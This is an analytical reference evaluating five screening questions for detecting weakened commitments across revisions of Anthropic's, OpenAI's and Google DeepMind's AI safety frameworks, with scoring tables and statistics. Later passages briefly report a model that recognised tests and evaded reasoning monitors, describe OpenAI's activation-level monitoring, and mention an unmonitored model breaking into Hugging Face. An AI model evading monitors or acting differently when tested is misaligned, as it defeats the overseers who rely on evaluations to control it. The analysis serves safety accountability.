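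Five of the seven false alarms come from changes that gave more people a say or more information. Narrowing the question to whether fewer or less independent people decide, or whether anyone learns less or later, would avoid those five and keep every correct flag in the table. The case for flagging changes in both directions is weaker here than for thresholds, because readers can usually see at once whether a board has gained or lost a vote but may need arithmetic to tell whether a reworded threshold went up or down.

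## Weakening that none of the questions catches

A better-worded question could flag the changes to safety drills that these questions missed, because those changes appear in the text. But a developer can also weaken a framework without any single change showing it, either gradually over several revisions or through how it applies a rule whose wording stays the same.

### Small cuts that add up

Suppose a framework requires 1,000 hours of expert testing before a release, and each of five revisions cuts the figure by 10%. The company's board examines only cuts of more than 15%.

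| Revision | Hours required | Cut from the last version | Cut from the first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 900 | 10% | 10% |
| Second | 810 | 10% | 19% |
| Third | 729 | 10% | 27% |
| Fourth | 656 | 10% | 34% |
| Fifth | 590 | 10% | 41% |

Five successive cuts of 10% leave 59% of the original testing, and the board examines none of them. If it had compared each version with the first, it would have stepped in at the second revision.

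The five screening questions set no minimum size for a change, so they would flag all five cuts. But a busy reviewer could then dismiss each flag because a cut such as the one from 729 hours to 656 seems too small to justify a meeting.

The nuclear rule allows the same kind of drift because it measures each increase in dose against the current gap below the limit. With a calculated dose of 5 units and a limit of 25, an operator who used the full allowance five times would raise the dose to about 13 without needing approval. But the limit stays at 25 however many changes the operator makes. A safety framework has no such fixed limit, since the developer can rewrite any part of it.

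Real revisions are less regular than the example, but Anthropic did drop one promise from its RSP in two steps. In version 1.0, it promised to have the next safety level's tests ready before training began. Version 2.0 weakened that promise and version 2.1 removed it, so a reader who compares 2.1 only with 2.0 would miss how much was lost since 1.0.

Comparing every revision with the earliest version would expose this, but it has two drawbacks. The first texts contained rules that few people would defend now, such as the circular one that required red-teaming before any internal use. Changes to those rules would come up again at every revision, and reviewers would learn to ignore them. The comparison would also miss cuts to anything the developer added after the first version. Anthropic introduced its threshold for an entry-level researcher's work in version 2.0 and dropped it in 3.0, so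 a reader with only versions 1.0 and 3.0 would not know it had existed.

A better baseline is the last version of each provision that somebody reviewed in full. In the example, nobody reviewed the cut to 900 hours, so the board would measure the next cut from 1,000 hours and find a reduction of 19%. Google DeepMind already compares each new version of its models with the last one it fully assessed. An occasional comparison with the earliest text would still be useful, because a reviewer can also approve too many small cuts in a row. Both comparisons can use the same five questions.

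### Rules rewritten after a breach

When Anthropic published version 2.0 of its policy in October 2024, it admitted four departures from the first version. It changed the text to resolve three of them, at least in part.

| What Anthropic had done | How it settled the matter |
|---|---|
| Finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline | Clarified how to measure the interval and extended it to six months |
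| Replaced the placeholder tests for autonomy without updating the policy | Removed the ambiguity about whether it needed an update |
| Left basic elicitation techniques out of some tests | Began tracking such gaps systematically |
| Ran tests in one area that it had not designed to establish the six-fold buffer | Changed the policy to note that it could not yet predict buffers with confidence |

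The missing techniques included best-of-N, in which testers take the best of several attempts, and chain-of-thought prompting, in which they ask the model to reason step by step. Anthropic had disclosed these gaps in an internal report and thought the tests were unlikely to have greatly understated the model's abilities. It judged that all four departures posed minimal risk.

There is a good case for calling this learning. Anthropic reported the lapses itself, and a first attempt at such a policy was bound to contain some bad rules. Anthropic also believed the replacement tests for autonomy were stronger than the placeholders, so following the old text exactly might have made its testing worse.

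But one of the two lessons Anthropic drew from its review was that its policies needed more flexibility. A company that draws this lesson whenever it breaks a rule will end up with rules too loose to constrain it. The change to the testing interval comes closest to excusing a breach, since Anthropic had been three days late and then extended the interval by about 90 days. The change to the buffer is easier to defend, though Anthropic conceded that it might need numerical predictions later, when abilities may improve less smoothly. It handled the missing techniques best, because there it corrected its practice.

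A sixth question could catch this pattern: would something the developer did in breach of the old text comply with the new one? For version 2.0, the answer is yes for the interval, the autonomy tests and the buffer. The detection question already flagged those changes, so the sixth would add no flags there, but a reviewer could use it to decide which flags to examine first and what to ask about them.

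The question works only for breaches that somebody has disclosed. In March 2026, Anthropic posted an updated policy for reporting RSP violations that gives employees more channels and a way to make informal inquiries. The company may learn of more breaches as a result, but outsiders still depend on what it publishes. The question would also miss a developer that loosens a rule just before having to meet it, because nobody has broken the old rule yet. Anthropic may have done this with the insider footnote in version 2.2.

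### Judgements under an unchanged rule

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, the entry-level researcher threshold, so the company did not need to produce the written case about models pursuing their own goals. It added that confidently ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had given a similar warning with the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5.

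Since version 2.0, the RSP had required Anthropic to treat a model as over a threshold if the company could not make the case that it was safely below. A strict reader could argue that a company with this much doubt should have treated Opus 4.6 as over. Anthropic could answer that it had judged the model to be below, even if the judgement was difficult, and that it did not rely on that judgement alone. When it launched Opus 4.5, it had promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, and it published the Opus 4.6 report with the announcement.

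The practical loss was probably small, because the report covered much of the same danger and Anthropic had first activated ASL-3 safeguards nine months earlier. But Anthropic could have accepted a little more doubt with each new model without changing the policy's text. The thresholds question had nothing to flag on 10 February, though it did flag the deletion of AI R&D-4 in version 3.0 two weeks later.

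Tests can also become weaker evidence even if the rule requiring them doesn't change. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The two models scored about the same on most alignment evaluations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects evaluations to become more misleading. He is probably right that the scores deserve less trust, since a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere.

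A sixth question cannot help with either problem, because there is no change to ask about. Someone outside the company has to review the same evidence and judge it independently, as METR did for Anthropic's July models. A developer could make such checks easier by recording, before it sees the results, what would persuade it that a model had crossed the threshold. Readers could then compare those records from one model to the next.

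### OpenAI's second framework

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets its legal duties. The document serves as OpenAI's official framework under California's SB 53 and as the public summary of the framework it needs for the EU's code of practice on general-purpose AI. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

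The two documents only partly overlap. The new document's highest tier for cyberattack has almost the same wording as the old document's Critical threshold. But the new document mainly covers models that OpenAI has released, and it has no rule that halts development when a model reaches the top tier. It also lists harmful manipulation, which is close to the persuasion category that OpenAI dropped in 2025. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory", has set no capability tiers for it, and expects to rely mostly on monitoring after release.

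OpenAI set out rules for revising the new document:

- The Safety Advisory Group, executive leadership and several named officers, such as the Head of Preparedness and the General Counsel, may propose an update.
- The legal department oversees the process and decides which updates the document needs.
- Material updates go "for oversight" to the board of OpenAI Ireland and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.
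- OpenAI publishes a changelog with its reasons within 30 days of a material update.
- It assesses the whole document at least once every 12 months.

The duty to give reasons improves on the Preparedness Framework, which no longer requires a written case for a revision. However, OpenAI does not define "material", and it is unclear whether either board has a vote. A weaker rule could also be in force for a month before the public learns of it, whereas Anthropic must publish a new version of the RSP by the day it takes effect.

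For the purposes of the EU code, OpenAI promises to draw up a remediation plan and update the framework's text "as appropriate" if it breaks its new framework. It could therefore correct its conduct, loosen the rule, or do some of each, as Anthropic did in 2024.

A reader who compares only versions of the Preparedness Framework will miss any cut to a duty that exists only in the second document. For example, OpenAI promises in that document to decide every six months whether to update its risk reports on its most capable models. It could switch to deciding yearly without changing the Preparedness Framework. The same problem arises with Anthropic's Roadmap and compliance papers, which are separate from the RSP.

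SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow the new framework, which it publishes under that law. OpenAI describes the Preparedness Framework as the place for practices that go beyond legal requirements. OpenAI may therefore be freest to withdraw its most demanding promises, such as the halt at Critical.

Reviewers could add a sixth question about whether a change moves a duty to a document with looser rules for revision. This would catch the move but not later edits to the duty in its new location. Under the procedure, the move already counts as a deletion unless the framework still binds the developer to the duty. To catch the later edits, a reviewer needs a list of every document in which the developer has made safety commitments, and has to ask the five questions whenever one of those documents changes.

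### New monitoring rules and an old text

OpenAI had already changed its monitoring practice when it announced on 18 August 2026 that it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework. It had previously concentrated its monitoring on internal use of frontier models and on its largest reinforcement learning runs. It now required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol.

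The system's detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, a small unit of text. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's reasoning and actions for signs of problems such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI estimates that monitoring increases the computing power needed to run the monitored models by roughly 20%.

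The new rules were a clear improvement. The Next Web reported that nobody had been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do. But OpenAI announced the rules in a blog post, so it could relax them without revising its framework, and their 20% cost gives it a reason to do so.

The new framework had apparently not appeared by early December 2026. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote that developers should be required to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, but it offered only "initial guidelines" for these documents. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from 17 November, still uses the tracked categories and the High and Critical levels of the April 2025 text.

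OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-6.2 Astra also go beyond what its framework requires. The model is the first OpenAI has released that meets the High threshold for AI self-improvement, for which the framework lists security as the only specific safeguard. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with admitting that the model had reached the threshold, and notes that it also increased monitoring and checked the model's alignment. He doubts that these steps would be enough if it mattered most. OpenAI could leave out the extra monitoring and alignment checks for its next model and still comply with the framework.

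The delay also creates a problem for whoever screens the new version. Suppose that version requires monitoring only for models at the Critical level. Compared with the April 2025 text, which has no such rule, this would add a requirement, and all five answers would be "no". But it would weaken what OpenAI announced in August, because OpenAI would no longer have to monitor GPT-5.6 Sol, which is below Critical. A screener therefore needs no extra question, but should compare the new version with both the April 2025 text and every safety rule OpenAI has announced since.

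A developer can also fail to do what its framework says, as OpenAI may have done with its old promise to test specially fine-tuned models. The reported end of the team responsible for OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is harder to judge. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team in July, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. The framework's text would be the same in either case.

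Settling such disputes takes inside access. In November 2026, OpenAI began a pilot in which four outside organisations assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The four are Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). They work within an agreed scope and publish their own findings, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. NPR reported in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access OpenAI's chief executive had said he would grant.

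An assessor with even limited access could answer questions that a reader comparing texts cannot, such as whether the August monitoring still covers every run that OpenAI said it would. But the assessor would need permission to examine that question, and OpenAI has a say in what the assessment covers.

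## How the questions score across all the revisions

Over the twelve revisions, the five questions flagged 50 of the 52 loosenings examined here, but also 14 of 22 changes that loosened nothing.

The table lists these 74 changes by date. A dash means the answer was "no", and "Disputed" means two careful readers could apply the definitions and disagree. All the verdicts, including those on what counts as a loosening, are this reference's own reading. A change that came up under two questions has one row, such as Anthropic's move away from fixed tests, which also ended the Board's approval of them.

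| Change | Loosening? | Safeguards | Thresholds | Detection | Conditions | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSP 2.0: 30-day log retention | Yes | Flag | – | – | – | – |
| RSP 2.0: multi-party controls | Yes | Flag | – | – | – | – |
| RSP 2.0: states that target Anthropic | Yes | Flag | – | – | – | – |
| RSP 2.0: expected red-teaming hours | No | Flag | – | – | – | – |
| RSP 2.0: example of a patching time | No | Flag | – | – | – | – |
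| RSP 2.0: distillation and scaled attacks | Yes | Flag | – | – | – | – |
| RSP 2.0: internal use | Yes | Flag | – | – | Disputed | – |
| RSP 2.0: interim measures | Yes | Flag | – | – | – | – |
| RSP 2.0: self-copying threshold made a checkpoint | Yes | – | Flag | – | Flag | – |
| RSP 2.0: AI research threshold added | No | – | – | – | – | – |
| RSP 2.0: six-fold buffer | Yes | – | – | Flag | – | – |
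| RSP 2.0: testing interval | Yes | – | – | Flag | – | – |
| RSP 2.0: 1% rule | Yes | – | – | Flag | – | – |
| RSP 2.0: fixed tests approved by the Board | Yes | – | – | Flag | – | Flag |
| RSP 2.0: wider exception for rivals | Yes | Flag | – | – | Flag | – |
| RSP 2.0: Responsible Scaling Officer's duties | No | – | – | – | – | Flag |
| RSP 2.0: internal critique and outside input | No | – | – | – | – | Flag |
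| Google DeepMind 2.0: security levels assigned | No | – | – | – | – | – |
| Google DeepMind 2.0: numerical testing schedule | No | – | – | Flag | – | – |
| Google DeepMind 2.0: models covered by tests | Yes | – | – | Flag | – | – |
| Google DeepMind 2.0: councils named | No | – | – | – | – | Flag |
| RSP 2.1: AI research threshold split | No | – | Flag | – | – | – |
| RSP 2.1: next level's tests | Yes | – | – | Flag | – | – |
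| OpenAI version 2: High models | Yes | Flag | – | – | – | – |
| OpenAI version 2: High self-improvement | Yes | Flag | – | – | – | – |
| OpenAI version 2: Critical models | Yes | Flag | – | – | – | – |
| OpenAI version 2: persuasion | Yes | – | Flag | Flag | – | – |
| OpenAI version 2: nuclear and radiological weapons | Yes | – | Flag | Disputed | – | – |
| OpenAI version 2: fine-tuned models | Yes | – | – | Flag | – | – |
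| OpenAI version 2: doubled compute | Yes | – | – | Flag | – | – |
| OpenAI version 2: automated tests first | No | – | – | Flag | – | – |
| OpenAI version 2: audits | Yes | – | – | – | – | Flag |
| OpenAI version 2: competitor clause | Yes | Flag | – | – | Flag | – |
| OpenAI version 2: baseline risk | Yes | Flag | – | – | Flag | – |
| OpenAI version 2: Preparedness team | Yes | – | – | – | – | Flag |
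| OpenAI version 2: documents for the Board | Yes | – | – | – | – | Flag |
| OpenAI version 2: advisory group appointments | Yes | – | – | – | – | Flag |
| OpenAI version 2: staff access | Yes | – | – | – | – | Flag |
| OpenAI version 2: case for a revision | Yes | – | – | – | – | Flag |
| OpenAI version 2: public disclosures | No | – | – | – | – | Flag |
| OpenAI version 2: yearly safety drills | Yes | Disputed | – | – | – | – |
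| RSP 2.2: insiders | Yes | Flag | – | – | – | – |
| Google DeepMind 3.0: manipulation added | No | – | – | – | – | – |
| Google DeepMind 3.0: help with cyberattacks | Yes | – | Flag | – | – | – |
| Google DeepMind 3.0: rivals' protections | No | Disputed | – | – | Flag | – |
| Google DeepMind 3.0: council names removed | No | – | – | – | – | Flag |
| Google DeepMind 3.0: response plans | Yes | – | – | – | – | Flag |
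| Google DeepMind 3.0: "body" to "function" | Yes | – | – | – | – | Flag |
| Google DeepMind 3.0: AGI Safety Council's review | Yes | – | – | – | – | Flag |
| RSP 3.0: entry-level researcher | Yes | – | Flag | – | – | – |
| RSP 3.0: pace of progress | Yes | – | Flag | – | – | – |
| RSP 3.0: software checkpoint | Yes | – | Flag | Flag | – | – |
| RSP 3.0: nuclear and radiological weapons | Yes | – | Flag | Disputed | – | – |
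| RSP 3.0: four-fold testing trigger | Yes | – | – | Flag | – | – |
| RSP 3.0: pausing | Yes | Flag | – | – | Flag | – |
| RSP 3.0: ASL-4 security for automated research | Yes | Flag | – | – | Flag | – |
| RSP 3.0: ASL-4 safeguards for new weapons | No | Flag | – | – | Flag | – |
| RSP 3.0: describing safeguards in advance | Yes | Flag | – | – | – | – |
| RSP 3.0: emergency rehearsals | Yes | Disputed | – | – | – | – |
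| RSP 3.0: Roadmap | No | – | – | – | – | – |
| RSP 3.0: notice to the US government | Yes | – | – | – | – | Flag |
| RSP 3.1: new baseline | Yes | – | Flag | – | – | – |
| RSP 3.1: considering a pause | No | – | – | – | – | – |
| Google DeepMind 3.1: security standard raised | No | – | – | – | – | – |
| Google DeepMind 3.1: new weapons level | No | – | – | – | – | – |
| Google DeepMind 3.1: stealth | Yes | – | Flag | Flag | – | – |
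| Google DeepMind 3.1: governance description | No | – | – | – | – | – |
| RSP 3.2: the Trust's powers and briefings | No | – | – | – | – | Flag |
| RSP 3.3: new types of weapon | Yes | – | Flag | – | – | – |
| RSP 3.4: added baseline | Yes | – | Flag | – | – | – |
| RSP 3.4: unredacted reports | Yes | – | – | – | – | Flag |
| RSP 3.4: coverage date | Yes | – | – | – | – | Flag |
| RSP 3.4: disclosing redactions | No | – | – | – | – | Flag |
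| RSP 3.4: several reviewers | Yes, on one reading | – | – | – | – | Flag |

### Counting the hits

Three fractions summarise the table:

- hit rate = loosenings flagged ÷ all loosenings
- false-alarm rate = other changes flagged ÷ all other changes
- share of flags that are correct = loosenings flagged ÷ all changes flagged

| Question | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Correct flags | Loosenings no other question caught |
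|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | 16 | 36 | 3 | 31% | 14% | 84% | 11 |
| Thresholds | 12 | 40 | 1 | 23% | 5% | 92% | 8 |
| Detection | 12 | 40 | 2 | 23% | 9% | 86% | 8 |
| Conditions | 6 | 46 | 2 | 12% | 9% | 75% | 0 |
| Oversight | 14 | 38 | 7 | 27% | 32% | 67% | 13 |
| All five together | 50 | 2 | 14 | 96% | 64% | 78% | – |

These counts treat a disputed cell as "no", but the procedure treats doubt as "yes". Under that rule, the set would catch all 52 loosenings, because the only two it misses concern safety drills and emergency rehearsals, which some readers would call safeguards. It would still raise 14 false alarms.

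Forty loosenings were each caught by only one question (the "Yes" rows with a single flag). For example, only the safeguards question caught Anthropic's footnote on insiders, and only the oversight question caught the loss of documents for OpenAI's Board. Dropping either question would leave many of these loosenings uncaught.

Without the conditions question, the set would have found the same 50 loosenings and raised one fewer false alarm. Five of the question's six hits were also hits for the safeguards question, since an exception to a safeguard usually means less protection as well. It may therefore not need to be a separate question, though a loosening outside the table supports keeping it. Google DeepMind used to promise that its argument for a model's safety "will be updated" through red-teaming and revised threat models. Since version 3.0, that argument "may be updated if deemed necessary",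 a change that the other four questions barely cover.

The oversight question produced half of the 14 false alarms. The narrower wording suggested earlier would cut the total to 9.

Neither overall rate would hold for a complete list of edits. The table includes changes that seemed worth discussing, so it has hardly any typo corrections, which the questions would not flag. Their absence makes the false-alarm rate look too high. The hit rate may also look too high, because the 52 don't include loosenings that nobody noticed.

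### Three simpler rules

The table compares the five questions with two simpler rules that a reader could use instead, applied to the same 74 changes.

| Rule | Changes to review | Loosenings caught, of 52 | False alarms, of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the five questions | 64 | 50 | 14 |
| Flag every change | 74 | 52 | 22 |
| Flag every change in a revision that the developer calls significant | 36 | 26 | 10 |

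Compared with flagging every change, the five questions reduce the number of reviews only from 74 to 64, and they miss two loosenings. Their advantage depends on trivial edits, which the table leaves out. If the twelve revisions also contained 300 harmless corrections, flagging everything would require 374 reviews, while the questions would still require 64. For a short revision such as version 3.2 of the RSP, a reviewer may as well read every change.

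The developer's own label is a much worse guide. Anthropic's changelog gives no size for version 2.0, but Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) called it "a significant update". A rule that counts that revision, Anthropic's "comprehensive rewrite" in version 3.0 and Google DeepMind's "most comprehensive" version 3.0 as significant catches half of the 52 loosenings. It misses the insider footnote, which came in a "minor revision", and the new baseline in Anthropic's version 3.1, which Anthropic described as mostly clarification. It also misses all 16 loosenings in OpenAI's "targeted improvements". A more generous reading that also counts OpenAI's revision as significant would catch 42. The rule also lets a developer avoid review by describing a revision in modest terms.

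The third rule comes from California's SB 53 (Business and Professions Code section 22757.12). A large developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, and it must review the framework at least once a year. A developer that breaks the law or fails to follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

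This rule has no score because the section does not define "material". The section lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, including thresholds, mitigations, third-party assessment, the security of model weights, safety incidents and internal governance. If any change of substance to one of these is material, the rule would flag nearly every row in the table, even the safety drills, which are part of responding to incidents. If "material" means that the change affects the risk of catastrophe, someone has to assess that risk before deciding whether the change needs review, which defeats the purpose of screening.

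The legal duty also applies to few of these revisions. Six of the twelve came out before 2026, when the section took effect. Five of the others are versions of the RSP, and Anthropic handles SB 53's specific requirements in separate compliance frameworks. The remaining one is version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, which has one loosening in the table. SB 53 is more useful after a revision has been flagged, because it can compel a developer to explain a change, which the five questions can't do.

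### SaferAI's scores

If the flags mark real weakening, we might expect outside ratings to fall after a heavily flagged revision. The most detailed ratings come from SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria for identifying, analysing, treating and governing risk. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it does not mention and 100% on one it meets to the highest standard. Firm promises score higher than wording such as "may consider". Anthropic received 34%, OpenAI 33% and Google DeepMind 20%.

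Google DeepMind published version 3.0 during this work, which allowed a comparison with version 2.0. Stelling and colleagues list five kinds of change that lowered a score:

- less detail on monitoring after release
- the optional updates to the argument for a model's safety
- less precise capability levels
- permission to weigh risk against competitors' models
- the removal of the councils' names

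The five questions would flag all of these. The first two loosenings are not in the table, so its list is incomplete.

The verdicts differ on two of the others. The table lists both the removal of the councils' names and the provision on competitors as false alarms, the provision because version 2.0 had a broader condition. Stelling and colleagues write that version 2.0 "contained no such provision". If they are right, the set has 51 hits out of 53 and 13 false alarms out of 21.

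SaferAI's overall score for Google DeepMind stayed the same despite the losses the questions flagged. It was 20% in July 2025, when version 2.0 was current, and 20% again for version 3.0. Improvements elsewhere may have made up for the losses. Google DeepMind's score on risk identification rose from 17% in the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025), a score sheet from July, to 22% in the later paper. But OpenAI's score also rose, from 27% to 32%, although OpenAI had not revised its framework, so a five-point rise can come from the scoring alone.

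Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reports that the July round also used 65 criteria. An earlier round in 2024 is harder to compare because SaferAI then assessed research papers and other documents as well as frameworks.

### Grades that went up

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, uses a panel of experts to grade the same companies' frameworks. The first two rows below come from the July and December 2025 editions of its *AI Safety Index*, and the last row comes from the 2026 edition.

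| Edition | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | C | C | D+ |
| December 2025 | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| July 2026 | B- | C+ | C |

Between the last two editions, Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's grades moved in the opposite direction from what the flags would suggest. Anthropic's grade rose, although it published versions 3.0 to 3.3 of the RSP in that time, which have 12 loosenings in the table. Google DeepMind's grade fell, although it published version 3.1, which mostly tightened its framework.

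Each of these changes was one step, and Anthropic and OpenAI had both moved one step in 2025 without a revision. The panel also changes slightly between editions, and each member decides how to weight the evidence. Google DeepMind's three-step rise in 2025 is harder to attribute to chance. It followed version 3.0, which had four loosenings flagged by the questions but also added a level for manipulation.

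A grade covers a whole framework, including what the developer added, while the questions are meant to identify what it removed. The 2026 panel praised Anthropic's "comparatively detailed safety framework" and also urged the company to reverse its retreat on pausing. Readers could take away either the praise or the criticism, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with the weakened commitments.

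The Institute's panel does its own grading, but it uses SaferAI's indicators and some of SaferAI's evidence, so it is not a fully separate check on SaferAI either.

Written comments on individual changes match the questions' flags better than grades do. A comment on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* called version 2.0's move away from predefined tests "strictly worse", and two questions flagged that move. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* described OpenAI's new rule on outside review as "weaker but more honest", since OpenAI had ignored its old promise of audits. The oversight question flagged the weaker wording, but its scoring has no way to count the honesty as an improvement.

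### Questions written with hindsight

The people who wrote the five questions already knew the revisions. Anyone who has seen Anthropic change a safeguard into something it will "aim" for is likely to ask whether a commitment has become an aim. A high hit rate on the same revisions is therefore partly due to that prior knowledge.

One partial check is to split the table by date and see whether the questions do worse on the later changes.

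| Revisions | Loosenings flagged | Hit rate | Other changes flagged | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to May 2025 | 30 of 31 | 97% | 9 of 11 | 82% |
| From September 2025 | 20 of 21 | 95% | 5 of 11 | 45% |

The hit rate barely changes between the earlier and later revisions. This isn't good evidence for the questions, because their wording wasn't fixed in May 2025 and the later revisions could have shaped it as much as the earlier ones did. Whoever read the revisions also judged which changes were loosenings and which ones to flag in the same reading, and someone who has just answered "yes" to a question will look harder for a case that proves it right.

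xAI's framework offers a small test on a developer outside the table. According to Stelling and colleagues, its February 2025 version promised outside testing of its safeguards and immediate notice to law enforcement. By August, the promise of outside testing was gone and the company only "may" notify. The oversight question flags the first change and the conditions question the second. But Stelling and colleagues chose these examples because they had lowered xAI's score, so they are not a random sample.

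OpenAI's promised rewrite of its framework could be a clean test of the questions if someone publishes their exact wording before it appears and does not change the wording afterwards.

### What nine hits out of ten would prove

Suppose that OpenAI's new version contains ten loosenings and the questions flag nine. The obvious estimate of the hit rate is 90%, but a set of questions with a true rate of 70% could do as well by luck. A standard method, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true rates that fit a result reasonably well:

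(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96 for the usual 95% confidence level. For nine hits in ten, the formula gives (0.9 + 0.192 ± 0.267) ÷ 1.384, or about 60% to 98%.

| Result | Observed rate | Compatible true rates |
|---|---|---|
| 9 hits in 10 | 90% | 60% to 98% |
| 20 hits in 21, later revisions | 95% | 77% to 99% |
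| 50 hits in 52, all revisions | 96% | 87% to 99% |
| 14 false alarms in 22 | 64% | 43% to 80% |

Even these ranges are too narrow for the real table. The formula assumes that each change is a separate random draw, but the same people wrote all the changes in a revision, often for one reason. OpenAI's single revision accounts for 16 of the 52 loosenings. With only three developers, nobody can say how the questions would do on a fourth. The formula also doesn't correct for hindsight, and a larger sample chosen in the same way would have the same problem.

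Measuring a true rate of about 90% to within five percentage points would take roughly 140 independent loosenings, nearly three times as many as the table has.

### A check with two readers

The questions are of little use if different readers answer them differently. A fair check would need two readers who have not seen the table. A third person would list every change in a revision, including the trivial ones, and give both readers the old and new passages without the developer's explanation. Working alone, each reader would answer all five questions about each change and separately decide whether it loosened the framework. The readers would compare notes only after recording their answers.

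The share of matching answers would make the readers look more consistent than they are, because most answers are "no". In the table, about 20% of the cells are flags. Two people who said "yes" at random 20% of the time would agree on 68% of cells (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8). A common correction, Cohen's kappa, subtracts this chance agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

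If the readers agreed on 90% of cells, kappa would be (0.90 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. Kappa is about 0 for random answers and 1 for perfect agreement. The check should report kappa separately for each question, since readers may agree about who gets a document but disagree about whether a test has become weaker.

No study seems to have measured how closely independent readers agree when they score revisions of safety frameworks. At SaferAI, one or two researchers gave the first scores, two more reviewed them, and the team worked on them until "disagreements were minimal". That process improves the final scores but does not measure how much independent readers would have differed. The Future of Life Institute keeps its reviewers' individual grades confidential. Stelling and colleagues also describe a 2024 rubric that grades seven criteria from A to F, which was proposed but not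 applied.

Outside raters can differ widely when they measure different things. SaferAI scored Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%, while AI Lab Watch, which also considers research and other safety practices, gave them 5% and 20%. The five questions are narrower, so readers should agree more often. But SaferAI's answer on whether Google DeepMind's provision on competitors was new differs from the answer in this table, even though the same two texts were available for both.
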